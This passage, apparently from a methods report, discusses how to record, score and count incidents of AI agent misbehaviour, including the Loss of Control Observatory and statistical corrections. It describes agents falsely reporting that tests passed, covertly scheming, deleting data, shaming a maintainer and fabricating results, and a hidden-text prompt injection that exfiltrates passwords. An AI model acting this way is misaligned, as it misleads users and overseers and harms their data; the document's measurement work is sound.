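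A provider can also update a grader without announcing it. To detect this, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, regularly has the current grader rescore an anchor set of old cases and compares the scores with fixed human labels. A change in the product under test cannot affect these cases, so a growing gap must come from the grader. In 60 simulated runs with a real change of grader version, the method attributed the change to the grader every time. When a stricter prompt also set off the alarm for the product, the method identified the right cause in 110 of 120 runs. Testing for a difference after every new score, without correcting for the repeated tests, raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

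*PromptOps* (2026) describes how an unchanged grader can come to agree less with people because the cases change. For example, a rubric tested on bug repairs may work badly if programmers start using agents to write documentation. Fixed anchors can miss this problem, so the maintainers should also have people label a few recent observations each month.

### Whether any description is free of theory

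Philosophers of science have long objected that nobody can observe without concepts, and the objection applies to registries too. Somebody decided what the log would contain and which commands would count as running tests. Hagar's TRACE, one of the fullest logs available, records changes to files within the agent's workspace because its designer expected changes there to matter. Even to record "the agent said that all tests passed", somebody had to choose that sentence from a long session.

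People who disagree about what an observation means should both be able to accept the description of it, but that description need not be free of theory. A reviewer who thinks the agent deceived the programmer and one who thinks it made a mistake can both accept that the log contains no test command. If they can't, the curator records a more basic description. For example, if one of them argues that a script called *check.py* is a test, the curator can record that the agent never ran *check.py* or any of the project's other scripts, and leave the definition of a test to the assessment.

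The same rule applies to wording. "The agent failed to run the tests" implies that it should have run them, and "the agent admitted" implies guilt, so "did not run" and "stated" are better. When reviewers cannot agree on a paraphrase, a direct quotation usually resolves the disagreement.

Separating observation from interpretation cannot recover what nobody logged. Two reviewers might agree on a description that omits the one fact that matters, such as an instruction in the hidden system prompt. That is a reason to keep the raw evidence, so that a later reader with a different theory can search it for what the description left out.

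#### Reasoning text

The rule is hard to apply to the text that some models write before they answer, because that text reads like an admission of guilt or evidence of innocence. The table shows three versions of what the agent's log might contain before the false claim.

| Reasoning text in the log | Observation that both sides can accept | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "I haven't run the tests, but the user wants them to pass." | the text contains this sentence, and the final message states that the tests passed | whether the sentence reflects what produced the message |
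| "The tests passed earlier." | the text refers to an earlier test run, and the log contains none | whether the agent was mistaken or was inventing an excuse |
| none | the log contains no reasoning text | whether the model wrote any, and what it contained |

The first version is strong evidence. Under Transluce's rubric, a line like this followed by an unqualified claim is a sign of flagrant behaviour. Ignorance is also a poor explanation, because the correct information was in the text just before the message. But a model's written reasoning may not be a complete or accurate account of how it reached its answer. A reviewer can reasonably label the case as deception on this basis, as long as they put the label in a signed assessment and keep the line itself in the observation.

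The agent's final action matters as well. Asad and colleagues' grader does not count a deceptive plan that the model considers in its reasoning and then rejects. If the agent had written the same sentence but then told the programmer that it had not run the tests, the registry should record an accurate report. A search for suspicious phrases in the reasoning text alone would list that session among the worst.

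Missing or innocent-looking reasoning does not show that the agent was honest either. Transluce treats a claim with no source in the session as a fabrication, even if nothing in the session shows what the agent believed. Some products hide the reasoning or show only a summary. If reviewers attributed deception only where the text reveals a motive, agents with visible reasoning would look more deceptive than agents with hidden reasoning. Analysts can use the "material seen" field to check for this by comparing intent labels only among sessions in which reviewers had the same kind of text.

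## Taking in reports from users and public sources

The reviewers who disagreed about the invented case had the session log, but many outside reports arrive without one. If the programmer had sent the registry only the screenshot and the comment "it lied about the tests", a curator would first have to find out what happened. The form the programmer filled in partly determines how hard that is.

### The reporting form

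Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. OpenAI's form for security researchers requires four fields, while the form from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, requires up to 20. Including optional fields, the forms have between 7 and 53. The systems also classify reports differently. Some sort them by the harm done, others by the attacker's tactics or the effect on the computer system, and two organisations have each written their own list of harms. Someone who wants to report one session to both a developer and an incident database has to describe it twice in different terms.

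Most of the forms have a field for the model's name, and users can add further detail only as free text. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version, how the user accessed the model, and the user's location, because local laws differ.

Longpre and colleagues' form, FLARE-AI, has six required fields and up to 30 in total. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could exploit the flaw maliciously, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions follow, so a reporter sees questions about attackers only if an attack is plausible. The programmer in the invented case would probably answer "no" to all three and skip the security questions.

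Reporters who don't know which model they used can select "unknown". Security researchers asked for this option because a compulsory menu without it forces people to guess. They also warned against making "unknown" too tempting. Registry maintainers who import an "unknown" answer should ask the reporter again if the model matters.

The finished report is a file in JSON-LD, a version of JSON whose fields link to published definitions. Software can read the model's name from it and suggest which developers and databases should receive a copy. But a well-formed file can still be wrong, as the paper's example shows. Its system field contains GPT-3.5-Turbo, while the description concerns weights extracted from two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. The only date is the report's creation date, in September 2025, although researchers had published this attack in 2024. A program that relied on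 these fields would file the case under the wrong model and the wrong year. The example also gives the severity as "high", which a registry should import as the reporter's assessment.

There is still little evidence that FLARE-AI works. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe. Security researchers among them used early versions to report real flaws they had found. They complained about ambiguous terms, the lack of an "unknown" option and file uploads with no room for an explanation, and the team fixed these problems. We can learn little from these sessions about how an ordinary user would manage with the form. Longpre and colleagues leave it to later research to determine whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster handling or better coordination between recipients.

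A behaviour registry also needs different required fields. The current six are an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and a timestamp. They don't include the surface or the log. A registry could drop the kind of impact, which a curator can work out from the description, and require the surface instead. It could also put the request for a log at the top of the form, so that reporters reach it before they lose patience.

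### Recording where a report came from

Outside reports need a few fields that planned tests don't. The table shows these fields for the programmer's report and for a real case. In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic disclosed the incident in October, and the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) briefly describes it.

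| Field | Programmer's report | Police tip, as taken from the timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Who reported it | the programmer, name withheld | a news agency, citing Anthropic |
| Original reporter's relation to the developer | customer | the developer itself |
| First-hand or second-hand | first-hand | second-hand |
| Evidence type | screenshot; log added two days later | prose account |
| Context cut | yes in the screenshot, no in the log | yes, no transcript |
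| What the curator checked | searched the log for test commands | nothing beyond the article |

These fields describe reports rather than events, so a registry that accepts outside reports needs an eighth table, in which each row holds one report and links to its incident. The AI Incident Database already does this. For example, its report 7977 belongs to incident 1697.

A reporter's relationship to the developer affects what they can see and what they might prefer to leave out. A developer has the complete logs but decides which cases to publish. A customer sees one session, and a competitor may have a reason to exaggerate.

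Outside researchers may be sure that a behaviour occurred without knowing whose model produced it. According to the Associated Press, Transluce found apparent attempts by AI agents to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada. Transluce couldn't confidently link the attempts to OpenAI, though they were consistent with activity it had recently attributed to the company's agents. The right entry for the developer is "unknown", with Transluce's opinion stored as a signed assessment. Entering "OpenAI" would record a resemblance as a fact, and later users of the data couldn't tell.

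Second-hand reports also introduce errors. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) is a Chinese article about the Loss of Control Observatory, which collects cases from X. The headline gives July's rise in incidents as 93.76%, but the text gives 93.67%, which is correct for a rise from 158 to 306. The text gives 1,664 as the number of incidents identified by 9 August, without a starting date, while the headline presents it as the number for 2026. Eastern Eye does the same with "more than 1,600". The observatory's data begin in October 2025, so the figure for 2026 alone may be lower. A curator should look for the original publication before copying a number from a news story.

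A news report about a collection of incidents can itself be recorded as an incident. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes the observatory's July count. A registry that imported both sources would hold some 300 incidents plus one entry that only summarises them. Marking that entry as second-hand and linking it to the observatory prevents it from being counted as a separate incident.

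### What each kind of evidence can prove

For a coding agent, the four common kinds of evidence rank as follows, strongest first.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Full session log | what the agent did and, if the log is complete, what it did not do | whether somebody edited the file before uploading it |
| Share link (a public page on which a chat app displays a conversation) | that the provider's site displays this conversation | what shaped the replies from outside the visible text |
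| Screenshot | how the screen looked, if the image is genuine | whether it is genuine, and what came before and after |
| Prose account | that somebody says it happened | almost everything else |

The log comes first because the false claim about tests partly involves something that didn't happen, and only a complete record can show that. For a chat app, a share link is often the best evidence available, and it is harder to tamper with than a log file on the user's computer.

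Shaffer Shane and colleagues go further and write that share links "cannot be doctored or faked". This is roughly true of the text, because the provider hosts the page and the user can't retouch it like an image. But users can strongly influence what the model writes. Someone could open a conversation with "Let's write a comedy about a lazy assistant. Whenever I mention tests, say that you ran them and they passed." Ten messages later, the assistant says that all 48 tests pass. The link is authentic, but the assistant is doing what the user told it to do.

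A curator who reads that conversation from the beginning will spot the trick. Someone who sees only a screenshot of its last two messages won't. Other influences may not appear on the page at all, such as stored notes about the user or standing instructions in the account's settings. The user may also have asked for the same reply many times and shared the worst one. If a model makes a false claim in 2% of replies, 50 attempts will produce at least one with a probability of 64%:

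1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

The curator should ask the user how many attempts they made and whether memory or standing instructions were on. It is also worth saving a copy of the page immediately, with its hash and the date, in case the user deletes the link.

Screenshots need more suspicion, since anyone can change a web page's text in their own browser before taking one. They can, however, show agents at work outside chat apps, often with a comment explaining what went wrong. Even a genuine screenshot can mislead if it leaves out the cause. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reproduce one in which a second model, whose job is to summarise Claude's reasoning for the user, declines to summarise a passage containing hidden characters. They present it as possible evidence that Claude was deceiving the summariser, but add that they couldn't verify the transcript. The user might equally have put the hidden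 characters into an earlier message that the screenshot doesn't show, so the record should include "context cut: yes" and leave both explanations open.

A model's confession can also mislead. In several of the observatory's examples, a model admits what it did after the user confronts it. One model had presented invented results for a trading strategy and then explained that it did so "to sound authoritative". Such an admission is just another reply, shaped by an accusing question, and a model can apologise for things it never did. Even if the programmer had asked the agent "Did you lie to me?" and got an apology, the log would be better evidence than the apology.

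### How the Loss of Control Observatory works

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, runs the observatory with money from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It looks for *scheming*, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviours such as ignoring an instruction or hiding an action. Their paper covers 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

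| Stage | What happens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | a search of X by keyword | 3,391,950 posts |
| Screening | a cheap language model discards posts that are clearly irrelevant | 183,420 reports |
| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6 scores each report from 0 to 9, and those with 5 or more count as credible | 895 credible reports |
| Deduplication | software and reviewers merge reports of the same event | 698 incidents |

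For the search to find it, a post must mention AI, contain a word that suggests scheming or alarm, and include an image or a share link. The keyword list has more than 1,000 entries, from "deceive" and "without permission" to "yikes" and a skull emoji. The programmer's post, "it lied about the tests", has a suitable verb and a screenshot but no word for AI, so the search would miss it unless the programmer had also named the product.

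The screening model is instructed to lean towards keeping doubtful posts, yet it still removes 94.6% of posts. The scoring model, which reads images as well as text, is much stricter. It is instructed to choose the lower of two scores when uncertain and to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. It must also mark experiments, which the researchers exclude from the count.

#### The scoring rubric

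| Score | Meaning, shortened |
|---|---|
| 0 | irrelevant, a joke or an advertisement |
| 1 | an ordinary error, a misunderstanding or deliberate misuse |
| 2 | a claim with no evidence |
| 3 | some evidence, but other explanations are at least as plausible |
| 4 | unusual behaviour, with incomplete evidence or unclear context |
| 5 | clear evidence that looks like scheming or a related behaviour, but partial, minor or somewhat doubtful |
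| 6 | strong evidence of a behaviour with limited scope |
| 7 | strong, verifiable evidence of a multi-step or notably covert behaviour |
| 8 | as 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert |
| 9 | unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour |

The screenshot from the invented case would probably score 3, because nothing in it contradicts the agent's claim. The case might score 5 or 6 with the log attached. The scoring instructions list pretending to run commands as an example of covert behaviour.

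A single scale is convenient for deciding what to read first, and the researchers use it this way for individual cases. It is less suitable as a registry field because it combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour. A perfectly documented false claim about tests would stay at 6 because it is a single action, but a reader who saw only the score might think the evidence was incomplete. A registry should store the two judgements separately.

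Of the 698 incidents, 516 had the minimum qualifying score of 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. Raising the threshold by one point would have left 182 incidents, so the total depends heavily on how the model distinguishes a 4 from a 5. The instructions are also not fully consistent. A claim without evidence scores 2 in the rubric, but elsewhere the prompt requires a score of 0 for any post without a transcript. One published example, about an agent that put malicious packages on a public software site, was included without a transcript. The researchers note the exception and consider the case authentic.

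The incident with a score of 8 concerned matplotlib, a widely used charting library. An agent submitted a change to the code, a maintainer rejected it, and the agent published a blog post shaming the maintainer by name. The maintainer wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later released its system prompt, which hadn't been written to produce such behaviour. Few reports will attract this much follow-up, but here it revealed the agent's instructions, which a screenshot would not have shown.

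#### Merging reports of the same event

Deduplication had three stages:

1. Software compared the summaries that the scoring model had written and grouped those with similar wording. This reduced 895 reports to 809 groups.
2. It then merged groups that mentioned the same product and the same kind of action, such as "Claude" and "deleted data". The combined posts had to lie within 60 days and share at least a little wording. This left 690 groups.
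3. Every group with three or more posts got a closer review, which split some groups and merged others. The total rose to 698.

Without this work, popular stories would have dominated the count. One agent that deleted a user's emails accounted for 112 of the 895 reports.

The second stage can also merge unrelated reports. If report A resembles B and B resembles C, it groups all three, even when A and C have nothing in common. The software combined six separate cases of Claude deleting data this way, including the deletion of a phone app's directory in December and of a Downloads folder in March. The third stage separated them.

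The observatory probably split another group of posts into too many incidents. It counted five posts about Replit, a service for building software with AI, as five incidents, but according to the paper's descriptions, two concern the deletion of one production database, two concern one wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of several agents' mistakes. The database case also closely resembles one that made the news in July 2025, three months before the collection period. If it is the same case, the observatory counted an old event as new because it used the date of the post. The effect on a total of 698 is tiny, but a registry that stores the time of the behaviour would avoid this error.

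The paper calls the third stage a manual review but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as software used for that step, so a model seems to have done at least some of the work. Nobody checked the groups with only two posts. A registry can limit the damage from grouping errors by keeping every report and recording each merge as a dated decision, so that a curator only has to change a link to undo a wrong merge.

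#### The check on 52 posts

To test whether a model could do the scoring, the researchers had two experts score 52 posts with the same rubric. The researchers used the average as the consensus when the scores differed by up to two points, and the experts discussed larger differences. Nine models then scored each post three times. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Opus 4.6 and the experts' consensus.

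The model therefore agreed with the experts more than they agreed with each other, but the comparison favours the model. An average of two people's scores has less random error than either person's score, so it is easier to agree with. The researchers also picked the best of nine models using these same 52 posts, so part of its lead may be luck. A fairer test would measure how closely the model and a third expert each match the same consensus on new posts.

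The more important limitation is that the researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour they had found. In the real stream, only about one screened report in 200 is credible, so even a very small error rate matters. If the model wrongly accepted one report in 1,000, it would add about 183 false cases, a fifth of the 895. No test with 52 posts could detect such an error rate. Having people read a random sample of the accepted reports would show how many are wrong, and a sample of the rejected ones would give some idea of what the model misses.

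MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot with a similar design, in which eight models and two expert reviewers classified reports from the AI Incident Database. Those reports had already been selected for the database, so the results wouldn't answer the question about posts on X.

### Does the observatory's trend show that models are getting worse?

The researchers compared the first 32 days of the period with the last 32.

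| | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Screened reports | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Incidents per 1,000 screened reports | 2.1 | 6.0 | 2.9 times |

More talk about AI misbehaving can explain some of the rise in incidents, but is unlikely to explain most of it. If incidents had grown only as fast as the screened reports, there would have been about 111 in the last 32 days, but there were 319. The trend also remained when the researchers used a statistical model to control for the daily numbers of screened reports and negative posts about AI. A few viral stories can't explain the rise either, because deduplication reduces each of them to one incident, or close to it.

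Three other explanations survive.

| Explanation | Why the comparison doesn't rule it out | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| People used agents more | screened reports include all sorts of complaints about chatbots, so they don't measure the use of agents | the number of agent sessions per month |
| People posted better evidence | a post counts only if the image is convincing, and users may have learned to show the log | the share of reports with a readable transcript, month by month |
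| Models became more likely to misbehave | this would also raise the share of credible reports | the same tasks, run on each new release |

Greater use is a strong candidate explanation for the rise in incidents. Several models and tools built for agents came out during the period. One was OpenClaw, which lets a model act on a user's email and files. It was released in November 2025, too late to have contributed much to the first 32 days, but it features in many of the later cases. Recounting the incidents without OpenClaw would show how much of the rise came from that one product. The observatory could also check the quality of the evidence using data it already has, because the scoring model records whether each post contains a transcript, a share link or only a description.

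Shaffer Shane and colleagues list the same three possibilities and accept that their method can't reliably track changes in the models' propensity to scheme. Their statistical tests establish that the rise is far too large to be day-to-day chance, but don't help to choose between the explanations, since all three predict a rise.

Later counts make a steady deterioration less likely. Over the original five months, incidents grew by about 47% a month. At that pace, ten a day in late February would have become nearly 70 a day by late July. Instead, the rate fell to about five a day in June, and IT之家 reports an average of 11.3 a day for the 30 days to 7 August, only slightly above March's peak of 10.5. Changes in the models could have caused this fall and rise, but so could a holiday, a change in X's search function or a popular post that encouraged others to share their stories.

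News coverage is no better for estimating how often models misbehave, because it doesn't include a count of the sessions in which a model behaved well. The OECD notes on its monitor that AI incidents have been getting more media attention while falling as a share of all AI news, and both trends come from the same articles.

### Reports that need special handling

Some reports contain material that a registry shouldn't publish immediately, or at all. The curator needs rules for these before the first one arrives.

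#### Personal information

The observatory removes usernames, display names and user IDs before anyone reads a post, and it uses only language models that don't keep the posts for training. The researchers reason that people who post such a transcript want others to look at it. That is partly right, but the paper also prints the number of each example post with a permanent link, which leads back to the account. Readers need the links to check the examples, so a registry can publish a redacted copy and give the link only to researchers who ask for it. It should always remove the details of customers and colleagues who appear in a transcript, because they never agreed to its being shared.

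Only three of the 12 systems in Longpre and colleagues' survey accept anonymous reports. Anonymity helps people who fear trouble at work, such as a programmer whose employer forbids sharing session logs. But the curator can't ask an anonymous reporter for a missing log unless the registry gives each reporter a private code for reading and answering questions.

FLARE-AI makes contact details optional, scans free text for personal data and replaces the reporter's identity with a hash. A random number would be safer than a hash, because anyone with a list of likely email addresses can hash each one and look for a match.

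#### Illegal material

In many places, possessing sexual images of children is a crime even for someone who only wants to report that a model produced them. Few of the 12 systems in the survey give reporters any guidance on this. The AI Incident Database does, and Google directs researchers to a separate channel for reporting illegal content. FLARE-AI screens for such material in its opening questions. If a reporter answers "yes", the system stops the normal submission and directs them to the proper authorities.

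Child-safety organisations suggested a second step to Longpre and colleagues. The evidence would go to a body such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the US or the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK. The registry would receive only a short notice giving the model and the type of risk, preferably chosen from fixed options, because even a written description can be illegal. The registry can then record the problem without holding the material, and mark the evidence field "withheld".

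A registry that collects images automatically has a harder problem, since its software may download something illegal before anybody has answered a question about it. It should get legal advice and set up a screening service before it starts collecting. Its staff also shouldn't try to confirm a report by reproducing the output.

#### Flaws that nobody has fixed yet

Suppose somebody reports that a hidden sentence on a web page makes a coding agent upload the user's passwords. Publishing the log would give attackers the method. Security researchers usually tell the company first and agree on a date for going public. FLARE-AI has fields for the reporter's disclosure plans, including a timeline such as 1 to 30 days. Recipients of reports told Longpre and colleagues that they urgently need to know whether a flaw is already public or soon will be. Of the existing systems, only those of Google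 and CERT, a coordination centre for security flaws at Carnegie Mellon University, collect this information.

For such a report, the registry can publish a stub with an identifier, the date of receipt and a hash of the evidence, and hold back the rest until an agreed day. The hash later proves that nobody altered the evidence in the meantime. If the flaw affects several developers, all of them need time to fix it. The registry should still release the report on the agreed day by default, and any extension should require a written reason. Otherwise, a developer could delay an embarrassing report forever. The invented case doesn't need an embargo because an attacker can't use it.

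Held-back reports and ordinary editorial delay both make the latest months appear to have fewer incidents than they did. The AI Incident Database's August roundup lists 148 incidents added from May to July 2026, the earliest of which happened on 18 March. A count of March's incidents made in April would have missed it. A registry should therefore mark recent months as incomplete and show how many reports it is still holding back.

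## Combining observations into rates and trends

Even after all the late ones have arrived, a registry's reports don't give the rate of a behaviour, because they leave out the occasions when it could have occurred but didn't.

### Choosing the denominator

Calculating a rate requires deciding what counts as an opportunity for the behaviour. Suppose the agent in the invented case finished 400 sessions in a month. It told the user that the tests had passed in 120 of them, and it ran no tests in 30. Six sessions are in both groups, which means the agent falsely claimed in those six that the tests had passed.

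| Opportunity | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| any finished session | 6 of 400 (1.5%) | How often does a user get a false claim? |
| a session in which the agent says the tests passed | 6 of 120 (5%) | How far can a user trust that message? |
| a session in which the agent ran no tests | 6 of 30 (20%) | How often does a skipped test run end in a false claim? |

All three rates are correct, but one agent's 1.5% can't be compared directly with another's 20%, because the first is a share of all sessions and the second is a share of sessions without tests. One rate can also change while another stays the same. If an update halved the number of sessions without tests, and the agent still made a false claim in a fifth of them, the rate per session would fall to 0.75% even though the agent was no more honest about skipped tests.

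A registry that can't store every uneventful session can keep every suspicious session and a random one in 20 of the rest, and record the sampling share. Each sampled session then counts as 20. A sample this small preserves the denominator well but gives an unreliable estimate of missed cases. If a reviewer found one more false claim among the 20 or so sampled sessions, the estimate would rise from 6 in 400 (1.5%) to about 26 in 400 (6.5%).

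### What a count of reports can show

Drug regulators have dealt with missing denominators for decades. The US regulator, the FDA, publishes reports of suspected side effects and warns that nobody can use them to estimate how often a reaction occurs. The number of reports depends on who has a reason to write one. *Post-marketing safety of pentosan polysulfate sodium* found that lawyers had submitted 49.2% of the reports on that drug and consumers another 30.1%, which suggests that lawsuits influenced the count.

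Besides proving that a behaviour exists, a large collection of reports can still show that the behaviour makes up an unusually large share of one model's reports. Drug-safety researchers call this a signal of disproportionate reporting. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, explain how to calculate it from four counts. The counts used here are invented.

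| | False test claims | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| model-a | a = 40 | b = 160 |
| all other models | c = 200 | d = 1,800 |

reporting odds ratio = (a/c) / (b/d) = (40/200) / (160/1,800) = 2.25

The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 3.3. To calculate it, the analyst takes the logarithm of the ratio, adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), and converts both ends back. By a common rule, a signal needs at least three reports and an interval entirely above 1, so model-a's result qualifies.

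The ratio of 2.25 depends on all four counts, and only one of them covers false test claims by model-a, so it doesn't mean that model-a makes such claims 2.25 times as often as other models. The ratio can change even if model-a keeps making false test claims at the same rate. If its developer fixed a fault that deleted files, and the other reports about model-a fell from 160 to 80, the ratio would double to 4.5. If a viral story then brought in 300 reports of false test claims by another model, the ratio would drop to 1.8.

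Several biases that drug researchers have named probably apply to language models too. The definitions in the table come from *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*.

| Bias | Effect on drug reports | Likely equivalent in a registry |
|---|---|---|
| Notoriety | reports rise after researchers identify a new side effect | users start checking for false test claims after reading about them |
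| Spillover | reports rise for similar drugs | users of other coding agents start checking too |
| Weber effect | reports rise just after a drug's launch and then decline | a new release looks worse than an old one |
| Masking | reports about other drugs hide an effect | a flood of reports about one model hides the same fault in another |

*Proportionate and disproportionate reporting of different infectious complications of disease modifying therapy* points out that doctors may report a severe complication more often than a mild one that is equally common. Similarly, programmers are more likely to report a model deleting a database than a model making an unfounded claim about tests. Duplicate reports also inflate counts. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* notes that a patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report the same event.

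Cutroneo and colleagues accept the method as a first screen, best suited to rare and unexpected reactions, but insist that someone then review the individual cases. They object to papers that use it to estimate incidence or rank drugs by safety. A registry can follow the same procedure. When the ratio for model-a crosses the threshold, a curator reads the 40 reports and merges any duplicates. If the cases still look valid, the maintainers run a planned test on model-a and its competitors to get the missing denominator.

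### When pooling reverses a comparison

Even when the denominators are known, pooling records from different surfaces can rank models incorrectly. In one invented test, testers ran model-a mostly through the API and model-b mostly in a chat app.

| | API | Chat app | Pooled | Surfaces weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| model-a | 18 of 900 (2%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) | 6.0% |
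| model-b | 1 of 100 (1%) | 72 of 900 (8%) | 73 of 1,000 (7.3%) | 4.5% |

Model-b has a lower rate than model-a on each surface but a much higher rate when the surfaces are pooled. This is Simpson's paradox, and it arises here because the behaviour is more common in the chat app, which supplied 90% of model-b's trials and only 10% of model-a's.

To avoid the reversal, the analyst calculates a rate for each surface and then averages them with the same weights for both models. Equal weights give 6.0% and 4.5%. To estimate what users experience, the analyst should weight each surface by its share of use. If 80% of use were in the chat app, the rates would be 8.4% and 6.6%. Model-b's rate is lower under any weights because it is lower on both surfaces. If each model had been better on one surface, the ranking would depend on the weights, so a registry should publish the weights it uses.

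The data still don't establish that model-b behaves better. The equally weighted difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1.8 to 4.8. The interval is wide mainly because model-a had only 100 chat trials. The pooled difference of 4.5 points is misleading, but its interval, from 2.6 to 6.4, excludes zero, so a reader who checked only for statistical significance would have accepted it.

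A published average can also hide how much it depends on the mix of tasks. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) used *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, to analyse 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. The model got about 47% of the coding items and 84% of the reasoning items right. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning items, while the framework's overall estimate is about 65%, midway between the two domains. For agents that operate a computer's screen, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) similarly recommends calculating a success rate for each app before averaging over apps.

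Like a changing mix of snapshots, a changing mix of surfaces can create a trend. If chat's share of model-a's use rose from 10% in January to 90% in June, the model's pooled rate would rise from 2.8% to 9.2% even if the rates on both surfaces stayed the same. The maintainers can prevent this by using the same surface weights every month, and can show each surface's line below the combined one.

### Intervals for rare and repeated events

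Arawjo (cited below on graders) mentions a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. Registries need uncertainty intervals even more than benchmarks do, because many of the behaviours they track are rare.

The usual formula, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for small counts. For model-b's one case in 100 API trials, it gives an interval from −0.95% to 2.95%, although a rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this:

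(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96. The interval runs from 0.2% to 5.4% for one case in 100, and from 0.7% to 3.2% for the six false claims in 400 sessions.

A behaviour that appears in none of 300 independent trials may still have a true rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the upper 95% bound is close to 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer and is easy to do mentally. Bootstrap intervals, which analysts calculate by repeatedly resampling the observed results, fail here because every sample drawn from 300 zeros contains only zeros, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against bootstrap intervals in general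 for samples of fewer than 100, based on extensive simulations.

#### Repeated runs of one task

The calculation above assumes independent trials. Runs of the same task usually resemble each other, because something about the task makes the behaviour more or less likely. Statisticians describe the resemblance with a within-task correlation, which is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if they always agree. It determines how many independent trials the runs are worth:

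effective trials = tasks × runs per task / (1 + (runs per task − 1) × correlation)

With 100 tasks, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 1,000/5.5, or about 182. The table compares ways to spend 1,000 runs at that correlation.

| Design | Effective independent trials |
|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks, one run each | 1,000 |
| 200 tasks, 5 runs each | 333 |
| 100 tasks, 10 runs each | 182 |
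| 20 tasks, 50 runs each | 39 |

A registry with a fixed budget should therefore add tasks before it adds repeats. If the behaviour never occurs in 100 tasks run ten times each, the upper bound on its rate is about 1.6%, not the 0.3% that 1,000 independent trials would give. The analyst has to take the correlation between repeats from other data, since results that are all zero contain no information about it.

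Attempts at the same task can be highly correlated. Luettgau and colleagues tested models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for agents, and found that for most tasks a model either succeeded in every attempt or failed in every attempt. Sessions from real use are also correlated if a few programmers contribute most of them, because each has particular habits and projects.

Analysts with plenty of cases can still use a bootstrap if they resample whole groups. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares two ways to do this. A cluster bootstrap draws people at random and keeps all of each person's texts. A hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the texts of each person drawn, which tends to give wider intervals. In a registry, tasks or programmers would take the place of people.

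#### These tasks, or tasks like them

The right interval also depends on what the figure describes. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set even if the evidence is too weak to expect the same difference in the wider population.

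The figure of 182 effective trials applies to the wider claim. If somebody wants to know only how often an agent misbehaves on those particular 100 tasks, the uncertainty comes from variation between runs and not from differences between tasks, so the 1,000 runs are as informative as about 2,000 independent trials. A registry that publishes the narrow interval must say that the interval covers only those tasks, because most readers will assume that the result applies to their own work.

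#### Whether a rise is real

Suppose false test claims rise from 6 of 400 sessions in September to 12 of 400 in October, with the same grader, rubric and surface. The rate has doubled, but the 95% interval for the change runs from about −0.6 to 3.6 percentage points, so the rise could be random variation. The registry would need about 1,500 independent sessions per month to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 1.5% to 3%. Smaller registries should compare quarters instead of months or accept that they will notice only large changes.

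Large registries have the opposite problem of too many false alarms. With 20 models and 50 behaviours, the maintainers would follow 1,000 rates, and a 5% threshold would raise around 50 false alarms a month even if nothing had changed. The maintainers can use a stricter threshold, or run more trials after each flag and publish a trend only if the new trials confirm it. They have to count the new trials separately from those of the flagged month, because that month is likely to be an unusually bad one.

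### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

So far, the calculations have taken every label as correct. A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of genuine cases that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of clean sessions that it leaves alone. The rate at which it flags sessions combines correct flags and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

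Rogan and Gladen solved this equation for the true rate in 1978, to correct the results of medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same solution to language models that grade other models:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

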